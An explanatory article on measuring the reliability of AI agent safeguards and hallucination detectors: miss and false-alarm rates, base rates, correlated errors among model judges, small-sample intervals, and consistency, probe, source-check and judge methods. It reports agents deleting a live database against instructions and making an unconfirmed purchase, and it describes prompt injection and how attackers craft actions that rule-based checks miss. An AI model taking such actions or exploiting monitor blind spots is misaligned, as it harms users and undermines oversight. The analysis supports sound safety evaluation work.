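# How reliable are the safeguards on AI agents and the tests for hallucination and bias?

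## What the safeguards are and how their errors are counted

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer whatever a person types into it. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps, acting through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". This independence accounts for most of an agent's usefulness and most of its risk, because a wrong action has already happened by the time anyone checks it, while a wrong sentence has no effect until somebody believes it.

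The accidents are often mundane. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions more serious ones. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

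Language models can also make errors without using tools. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. Because unsupported statements count, a clause that a model adds when summarising a contract is a hallucination if the contract lacks it, even if most contracts of that type contain it.

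A model is biased if it systematically treats or describes groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications, and someone tests it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If applications with names common in one ethnic group consistently score lower, the model is biased. A gap in a single pair would show very little, because a model's answers vary from run to run anyway.

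### When each safeguard acts

A safeguard is anything added to prevent, block or reveal a harmful action or a faulty output. Tests that only reveal faults count as safeguards because a buyer who learns of a fault can refuse the product or restrict its use.

| When | Safeguard | What a miss looks like | What a false alarm looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Bias test: a comparison of a model's answers across groups of people | The test shows no difference although one exists | The test shows a difference that is chance, or that the task justifies |
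| Before an action | Approval prompt: a request that a person allow or refuse one action | The person allows a harmful action | The person refuses a harmless one |
| Before an action | Action check: a program, usually another model, that allows or blocks the action in a person's place | The program allows a harmful action | The program blocks a harmless one |
| During the work | Sandbox: an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach | The agent does harm inside the limits, or gets past them | The limits stop legitimate work |
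| After an answer | Hallucination detector: a program that scores an answer for how likely it is to be false or unsupported | A false statement passes as sound | The detector flags a sound statement |
| After a task | Log review: a person or program reads the record of what the agent did | The reviewer overlooks a harmful action | The reviewer reports a harmless one |

A safeguard that acts earlier can prevent more harm but has less information. An action check evaluates a proposed command before it runs, so it can only use a prediction of the consequences. A log reviewer can read the whole run, including the consequences, but too late to prevent damage such as deleted files. A hallucination detector runs after the model has written its answer, and whether it runs before anyone reads that answer depends on the product that uses it.

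Each of these positions has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues note that people who oversee automated systems tend to trust them too much, and that many decisions come too fast for a person to review. A sandbox keeps the agent from doing work that requires direct access to the outside world.

### What a claim of reliability has to state

Bengio and colleagues define a reliable system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which it was designed. The definition is reasonable, but to judge whether a product meets it, readers also need to know which failure the claim of reliability concerns, in what use, at what error rate, and compared with what alternative.

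A system can avoid one kind of failure and still be prone to another. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to split an agent's reliability into four parts. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool times out or the user rewords the request. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that the damage stays bounded when something goes wrong. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

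The same safeguard can have very different error rates depending on how it is used. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text-matching rules, one type of action check, on several collections of agent actions. The rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked in a collection that the rules' makers had already used to patch them, and 52.9% in a collection about cloud accounts, databases and similar matters, which the rules do not target.

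The error rates that industries accept differ by many orders of magnitude. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while researchers testing AI safeguards in this area mostly report errors in whole percentages. Whether a given percentage is good enough depends on how much harm one miss does and how many dangerous cases will arise.

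Vendors leave out the comparison more often than any other part of a claim about a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the extra risk that releasing a model adds to what existing technology already poses, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards. An action check that misses 10% of dangerous actions is better than no check but worse than never giving the agent permission to delete anything. It could be better or worse than a person who clicks "allow" all day, and the only way to know is to measure how many dangerous actions that person approves. A complete claim is specific enough to dispute, as in this example with invented numbers: "On file-handling tasks in one company, the check let through 10% of deletions that the user had not asked for, while the approval prompts it replaced had let through 20%."

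### Accidents and attacks

An agent can take the same harmful action by mistake or because someone caused it to. The most common way to deliberately cause a failure is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry, to divert it from its user's task. Bengio and colleagues point out that these attacks are hard to stop because neither the user nor the developer controls the content.

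For accidents, an error rate works much as it does in medicine or engineering. The cases arrive in some natural mix, a sample of past cases resembles the future ones, and a 10% miss rate means that about one dangerous action in ten will get through. The rate doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because he looks for a case that the safeguard misses and then uses it as often as he likes. Yang says that someone who knows the text-matching rules can write an action that none of them matches, whatever their average miss rate.

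Anyone reporting a test result therefore has to state which of the two it covers. Rabanser and colleagues limit their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults. Yang's collections contain actions that people or models wrote in advance, without adapting them to the checks under test. In an adaptive test, the attacks are designed against the particular safeguard, and a good score on a fixed list is weak evidence of how well the safeguard will do.

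### The four outcomes

Each case a safeguard handles is either bad or good, and the safeguard either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. An action check misses 10% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
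| The check flags it | 90 (hits) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,089 |
| The check lets it pass | 10 (misses) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad cases that the safeguard lets through, here 10 of 100 dangerous actions, or 10%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Each of these rates is calculated from one column of the table. Precision is calculated from a row and is the share of flagged cases that are in fact bad, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

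Research papers use other names for the same quantities. "Recall" and "true-positive rate" both mean one minus the miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies terms from statistical testing to monitors, so a false alarm is a type I error and a missed detection is a type II error.

Accuracy, the share of actions a check judges correctly, is best ignored. The check in the example judges 98,991 of 100,000 actions correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%, but a check that never flags anything would score 99.9%. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues against plain accuracy for this reason, since a program can match the score by always predicting the common kind of case when the other kind is rare.

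Sorting real cases into the four cells takes more judgement than the table suggests. The checks in Yang's study could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person for review. Of the 560 actions that one check should have blocked, it sent 47 for review. Those referrals are hits only if a competent person reads them. Yang scored referrals both as hits and as misses, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on the scoring, each time in favour of the check that sent more actions for review. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study counted referrals.

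### Why most alarms can be false

When there are 999 safe actions for every dangerous one, a check that catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will raise false alarms about eleven times out of twelve. This happens because of the base rate, meaning how common bad cases are among everything the safeguard sees. Safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by so much that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than true ones.

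With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, precision is

(1 − m) × b / [(1 − m) × b + f × (1 − b)].

Holding the invented check fixed and changing only b gives:

| Dangerous actions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Programs that watch a network for break-ins have the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, their performance is limited by the false-alarm rate rather than the ability to recognise attacks. The same is true of the invented check. Halving its miss rate to 5% raises precision from 8.3% to only 8.7%, while halving its false-alarm rate raises it to 15%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.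 Most alarms can be false even at much higher base rates. In the University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, a detector is right 90% of the time on traffic of which 1% is hostile, and about 92% of its alarms are false.

Half of the 1,119 actions in Yang's collections are ones that a check should block. This mix is sensible for measuring miss rates, because rare cases would give a tiny sample, but precision computed on it is almost no guide to precision in deployment. The miss rate and false-alarm rate are more likely to carry over, provided the test cases resemble those in deployment. The reader can then use the formula to calculate precision from these rates and the local base rate.

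Measured precision can be poor even on test data. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from established agent-safety monitors were raised on safe runs. According to the same paper, repeated false warnings make users less trusting and less ready to respond. The four-cell table then no longer describes the whole system, because a hit that a tired operator dismisses has the same result as a miss. A high false-alarm rate can therefore raise the whole system's miss rate.

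### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Many detectors and checks give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. Because flagging every case would reduce the miss rate to zero, reports should give the miss rate together with the false alarm rate at the same stated threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores separate bad cases from good ones, without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound answers 0.5 and 0.2. A hallucinated answer can be paired with a sound one in six ways, and it has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5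 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rabanser and colleagues count pairs the same way to grade an agent's confidence in itself, pairing tasks it completed with tasks it failed.

AUROC compares bad cases with good ones in pairs, so it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing detectors across test sets, but not for an operator who needs to know how many alarms will be real. It also averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless at a false-alarm rate an operator could tolerate. For example, if the scores of good and bad cases each follow a bell curve of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half the bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one case in a thousand is bad, about 5% of its alarms would be real.

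Changing the threshold does not always fix a monitor that raises many false alarms. In the study of agent-safety false alarms, true and false alarms often had similar scores and were mixed together in the ranking, so a stricter cutoff would have discarded real warnings along with false ones.

### How errors add up over many actions

A miss rate is the chance that a check fails to stop a single dangerous action. An agent that works all day may attempt several, and the person responsible usually cares whether any of them gets through. If the miss rate is 10% and misses are independent, the chance that the check stops ten dangerous actions in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 65%.

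With a better check, a miss still becomes likely, but only after more dangerous actions. If a check misses 1% of dangerous actions, the chance of at least one miss is just under 10% over ten such actions and 63% over a hundred. To be 95% sure of stopping all ten, an operator would need a check with a miss rate of about 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the ten actions are independent, which they may not be. If a check always returns the same result for the same command, ten copies of one command either all pass or all fail, and the chance of at least one error stays at 10%. With ten different commands, the chance is closer to 65%. The 65% figure applies to an attacker who can rephrase and retry, and the chance is higher if he learns from each refusal. Any report of an attack test should therefore state the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues accordingly chart prompt injection by the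 share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* defines false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step even though the whole sequence is safe. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, independently, about 39% of safe fifty-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. A vendor who counts by step can therefore report a much lower false-alarm rate than a customer who counts by task, even for the same product.

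### Two safeguards on the same action

The usual response to an imperfect safeguard is to add another, which engineers call defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues define it as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others remain. This protection depends on the safeguards being independent.

If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and a system blocks any action that either check flags, the combined miss rate depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the dangerous actions that the first let through, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both checks miss the same actions, the second adds nothing, and together they still miss 10%. Testing each check separately doesn't measure this overlap, so someone has to run both on the same cases and count the dangerous actions that both miss.

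Yang did this with the rule set and four language models acting as judges, on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The text-matching rules missed more on their own, 13.4%, but adding them to a judge helped far more than adding a second judge. The rules and a judge that missed 10.5% both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

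Yang puts such results on one scale by calculating how many independent layers of average quality would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is ln(P) / ln(g), where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two fully independent layers score 2. The pair of judges above scores about 1.3, and the judge with the rules scores about 2.1.

A second layer's own score is therefore a poor guide to what it will add. When Yang gave the rule set an extra pack of rules for cloud services, its own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses). But when added to any three of the judges, the improved rules caught no more dangerous actions than the old ones had. On the cloud-related collection, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

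Other studies also suggest that pairing two models can be unreliable because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Shared mistakes limit the benefit of voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an exam question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

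It is less clear whether the models share blind spots or the cases are hard for everyone. *Great Models Think Alike* found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the measure, and concludes that the data cannot settle the question. The distinction matters to someone designing a better judge, but not to someone deciding whether to install a second one, because the joint miss rate is the same either way.

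Adding a layer also adds its false alarms. In the invented example, adding a second check of the same quality with independent errors, and blocking whatever either one flags, would raise the hits from 90 to 99 and the false alarms from 999 to about 1,988. If the operator instead blocked only what both checks flag, false alarms would fall to about ten and precision would rise to 89%, but the pair would miss 19 dangerous actions where one check missed ten. If both checks raise the same false alarms, requiring them to agree removes none of those alarms.

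### What a small test can show

Dangerous cases are expensive to collect, so the samples are often small. If a check misses 2 of 20 dangerous actions, its miss rate in the test is 10%, but its long-run rate could easily be different. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the sample. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the long-run rate.

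The formula that most people learn first takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. For 2 misses in 20 it gives a range from −3% to 23%, and a negative miss rate is impossible. With no misses at all, the formula gives a range of zero width, as though twenty successes proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found its ranges too narrow on small samples; even with 100 cases, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can compute. The Wilson interval for the same observed miss rate of 10% shrinks like this:

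| Misses in the test | 95% interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 2.8% to 30% |
| 20 of 200 | 6.6% to 15% |
| 200 of 2,000 | 8.8% to 11% |

Testing ten times as many cases narrows the interval by roughly a factor of three. The Wilson intervals for Yang's two headline pairs do not overlap, at 3.6% to 7.3% for the two judges and 0.6% to 2.6% for the judge with the rules. But across all the pairs in the study, when referrals count as catches, Yang's more conservative intervals for the number of effective layers overlap in 10 of the 24 comparisons between a pair of judges and a judge with the rules.

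All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Twenty variations on one scenario are closer to a single case than to twenty. Bowyer and colleagues show that when questions are clustered like this, the intervals are unreliable on small samples, even with the usual correction for clustering.

A confidence interval matters most when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still compatible with that result at the 95% level makes this chance 5%, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives it as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials this is very nearly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no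 complications. With no failures in 30 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. With none in 100 trials it could be 3%, and with none in 300 trials, 1%. By this rule, supporting the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion hours would take three billion hours without one.

When estimating a check's miss rate, n should count only the dangerous actions it faced. A company may report that its agent took 100,000 actions without an incident. By the rule of three, the incident rate is then at most about 3 per 100,000 actions of the same kind. But if only 100 of those actions were dangerous, the check has faced only 100 trials, and its miss rate could be as high as 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for people who assess medical treatments, also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a report gives zero events. The count can also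 be zero because no one looked for incidents.

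## How hallucination detectors work

A hallucination detector can base its score on the model's other answers to the same question, the numbers the model computes while writing, reference documents, or another model's assessment. Each method misses a different kind of error.

The choice of hallucination detector depends on how much access the user has to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a common test bed for 16 detectors, sorts methods by the access they require. Black-box methods need only the text of answers, grey-box methods also need the probabilities the model gave to its words, and white-box methods need the model's internal numbers. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet always gets the text, sometimes the probabilities, and almost never the internal numbers.

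| Method | Access | Extra work per answer | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Text; some versions also use probabilities | Several more answers, then comparisons among them | The same false answer every time |
| Probe | Internal numbers of the model, or of a second model that reads the answer | Very little, but training needs many labelled examples | Errors unlike those in the training examples |
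| Source check | Text and a set of documents | Searches and model calls for every claim | False claims that a document supports |
| Judge | Text | One or more calls to the judging model | False claims that the judge also accepts |

### Consistency methods

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to its probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which the model puts a high probability on "footballer" because its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions. When the model is asked about each man repeatedly, its answers will therefore agree about Messi but differ about John Smith.

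SelfCheckGPT uses this difference to detect hallucinations from text alone. The model writes its main answer with the randomness turned off, then twenty more with it on. For each sentence of the main answer, a language model checks whether each of the twenty samples supports it. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all twenty. A sentence that five samples support and fifteen do not scores 0.75.

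The passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiments averaged eight sentences, so checking one took twenty extra passages and 160 yes-or-no questions. Manakul and colleagues concede that this version takes a lot of computation and suggest replacing the questions with a smaller model trained to spot contradictions. Their version that needs the least computation only counts words, on the assumption that a word that appears in one sample out of twenty, such as an invented birthplace, is probably wrong. All the versions that score by sentence struggle when a sentence gets a date right but a place wrong. As *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) points out, SelfCheckGPT cannot mark which part of the sentence is wrong.

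Comparing answers raises another problem, which is that a model can word one fact in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens, and a measure of how much the strings vary would report disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature, measure variation in meaning instead. Their procedure has three steps:

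1. Ask the same model the same question ten times, changing nothing but the random draw.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement (they used GPT-3.5).
3. Work out each group's share p of the answers and compute −Σ p ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the groups.

The result is the semantic entropy. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter.

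| How ten answers fall into groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in one group | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of one | ln 10 | 2.30 |

Estimating p by counting answers, as here, requires only the model's text output. The main version in the Nature paper adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group, which requires grey-box access. The two versions performed about equally well.

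The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Semantic entropy can flag that model. But a model that answered G12D ten times out of ten would have one group with p = 1 and a score of 0, the same score as ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

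In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and fifteen randomly sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, consistency methods will miss a growing share of errors.

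Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in the training text are one cause but did not test this. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) identifies another, with a proof that covers a broad class of regression models but not language models. If a feature strongly predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it, the trained model makes confident predictions even for cases that were not in that data, and no fixed confidence threshold separates those predictions from knowledge. For instance, if most people with a certain surname in the training text come from one country, a model might always name that country when asked about someone with the surname who does not appear in the text.

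Consistency methods also raise false alarms when correct answers differ. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the semantic entropy was high although neither answer was wrong. A request such as "name a river in France" would have the same effect, because a model can correctly answer it in dozens of ways.

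Long answers need more preparation because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They collected three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the results over the questions.

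Even for a single short answer, the method needs computing to group the ten samples as well as to generate them. It compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group, which takes 18 judgements if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if none do. According to the Oxford announcement, the method can take several times as much computing as a plain answer. Using the token probabilities of the one answer the user receives takes less computing because it needs no extra samples, but it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording.

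### Probes on a model's internal numbers

For every token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers in a series of layers. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that turns the activations from one layer into a hallucination score. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

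score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ an S-shaped function. Training sets w and b so that the scores match a collection of answers that somebody has already labelled true or false. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, credit Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell with first applying such classifiers to hallucination.

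Many probes give one score to a whole answer, which is of limited use when a page of mostly sound text contains two invented references. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because an invented name occupies particular tokens, whereas a false claim may be spread over a sentence. To get labels, they had models write long answers full of specifics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The probe's score for an entity is the highest score of any token in it, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

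Such a probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. It also works early enough to interrupt an answer. In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and returned "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. The main expense is labelling answers for training, although labelled answers from one model can be used to train a probe for another. A more accurate variant also trains small add-on components inside the model. These can change what the model writes, so training has to penalise departures from its original behaviour.

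*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes to detect hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B model. One finds the stretches of text that contain a checkable claim, and the other uses the model's activations across each stretch to estimate the probability that the claim is a hallucination. If the probability is high, the model has to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two more probes grade the withdrawal or correction. Grading this way costs about one ninetieth as much as using the much larger model with web search that supplied the training labels.

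A probe can look for signs of error even before the model begins its answer. Roy and colleagues probed activations after the model had processed the question but before it produced a token, and found a weak signal of whether the answer would be wrong. The signal appeared only in some of the larger models they tried, none of which exceeded 7 billion parameters. They also tested whether the probe had found a cause of hallucination by shifting the activations along the direction it had learned. Across 42 combinations of model and shift strength, this never corrected a wrong answer. The probe may have detected something that accompanies errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude. Either way, a probe that detects errors should not be presented as a way to correct them.

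Which errors a probe misses depends on its training. A probe trained to detect invented entities is likely to miss a claim in which every entity is real and only the relation between them is false, such as "Alexander Fleming discovered insulin". Obeso and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach, though their labelling model sometimes marked whole phrases, which caught some of these errors.

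A probe can also learn the wrong thing from good labels. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a widely used dataset in which models answer questions, summarise articles, or turn structured data into prose. One model hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-prose answers and in about half of the others. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the type of task, and a simple probe identified it without error. On different data, where this shortcut no longer worked, the detectors tested in the paper did little better than guessing.

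The labels used to train probes are also sometimes wrong, and the probes learn those mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling procedure on Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors.

Some probes predict something narrower than whether an answer is true. A semantic entropy probe, for example, uses the activations from one answer to predict what the semantic entropy of ten would have been. This removes the need to sample ten answers, but the more accurately the probe predicts semantic entropy, the more reliably it will miss errors that the model repeats every time. Other internal measures also miss some kinds of bad answers. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), a measure based on the model's attention detected irrelevant answers well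 but rated incoherent answers as less suspicious than normal ones.

Customers of a closed model cannot attach a probe to it, but they can run its answers through an open model and probe that one instead. Tan and colleagues scored each answer as (1 − λ) × s + λ × v, where s comes from the model that wrote the answer, v comes from a second model that only reads it, and λ sets the balance. A second model helps catch repeated errors because two models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* also uses a second model's activations to mark the exact words at fault. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), locating the faulty tokens is harder for probes than judging a whole response.

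### Source checks

A source check compares an answer with documents. Obeso and colleagues describe the standard sequence, in which a model splits the answer into separate claims, a search finds passages that bear on each claim, and a model checks whether the passages support it. Two well-known systems, FActScore and SAFE, follow this sequence.

Suppose an assistant summarises a lease by writing, "The lease runs for three years from 1 March, and the tenant may end it with two months' notice." The sentence makes four claims: the length, the starting date, the tenant's right to end the lease, and the notice period. If the lease requires three months' notice, a detector that checks each claim against the lease should pass the first three and flag the last. A reviewer can then look up the clause, which makes the verdict easier to audit than a score computed from the model's activations.

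The final step resembles SelfCheckGPT, except that the reference text is a document instead of another sample from the model. Manakul and colleagues tried replacing their twenty samples with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Their best version improved, but they noted that nobody can supply a database for every use of a language model. *The System Hallucination Scale* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in its review of detection methods. Source checks are precise where a suitable body of text exists, but there is none for most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting.

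A claim that a document supports can still be false. For example, a shop's price list from last year may put delivery at 5 euros when the fee has since risen to 7. A source check against that list would pass the answer "5 euros" and fail "7 euros". Those results are correct if the task was to summarise the list, but wrong if the customer wants to know what delivery costs today. Whoever installs a source check has to decide whether it should test agreement with the documents or accuracy about the current facts. If it should test accuracy, they also have to keep the documents correct and up to date.

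Retrieval can also go wrong even when the documents are accurate. A search for John Smith may return a page about a different John Smith, which then appears to contradict a true claim or confirm a false one. More often the search finds nothing. An invented court case won't appear in any archive, but many true facts about obscure people won't either. A check that flags every claim without a matching document wrongly flags those true facts, but one that lets such claims pass misses the inventions. Obeso and colleagues flagged claims without a matching document, which may account for some of the incorrect flags in their labels.

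Splitting an answer into separate claims also introduces errors. A detector might split "Sales fell because the company raised its prices" into two claims, that sales fell and that prices rose. If the company's annual report supports both, the sentence will pass even when the report attributes the fall to a strike.

Checking an answer against retrieved evidence is slow because one sentence can yield tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. Obeso and colleagues consider such pipelines unsuitable for checking an answer while the model is still writing it. Li and colleagues found that gathering evidence often accounts for most of the resources a detector uses. Many products attach references to their answers without checking that the references support them. Müller and colleagues warn that this may raise users' trust more than it raises reliability, since displaying a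 citation is easier than verifying it.

### Models as judges

The simplest detector to build prompts a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. The answer can be the model's own. In one version, described by Farquhar and colleagues, the model first generates several alternative answers, then is shown them with its main answer and asked whether the main answer is true. The detector's score is the probability the model assigns to "true". An even simpler version prompts the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Li and colleagues observe that this is only useful if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

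More often the judge is a different model. The judge needs only the text and may take a single call, so this method suits closed models and small budgets. Without documents or a search tool, the judge can only compare the answer with what it learned in training. If both models learned the same misconception, the judge will accept the error. If the answer concerns an event that happened after both were trained, neither has the facts. The overlap in what the two models learned is largest when a model judges itself. It is also likely to be larger for two models from the same developer than for models from different developers, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer more often agree on the same wrong answer.

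Tan and colleagues found that two models shared only 9.6% of their repeated errors, which supports using a second model as a judge, preferably one from another family. But this figure is not a judge's miss rate. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model consistently produced it on its own, and a judge can approve a plausible falsehood that it would never have produced itself.

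Detectors can also make errors when they are built on a different model from the one they check. Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another's answers and found that detection was worse for answers from larger models. They suggest that a smaller model may not contain the facts needed to identify a correct answer. A weak judge might also flag true statements because its training data didn't include them.

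The other detectors also use judges. SelfCheckGPT uses a language model to check whether a sample supports a sentence, semantic entropy uses one to check whether two answers mean the same thing, and source checks use one to check whether a passage supports a claim. Language models also labelled the training data for the probes built by Obeso and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues. A systematic mistake by any of these models carries over to the detector, even in products not advertised as using a judge. Müller and colleagues conclude that people need to check a judge against human verdicts before relying on it.

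Some theorists regard this dependence as unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that any trained detector will meet cases unlike its training data and get some of them wrong, so adding a detector moves the problem from the model that writes the text to the detector. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a proof that every language model must err on some inputs and applies it to the model that does the checking. Neither argument shows how often a detector will fail, and one that must sometimes fail could still catch nearly all the errors that occur in practice.

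### What a detector can learn from correct text

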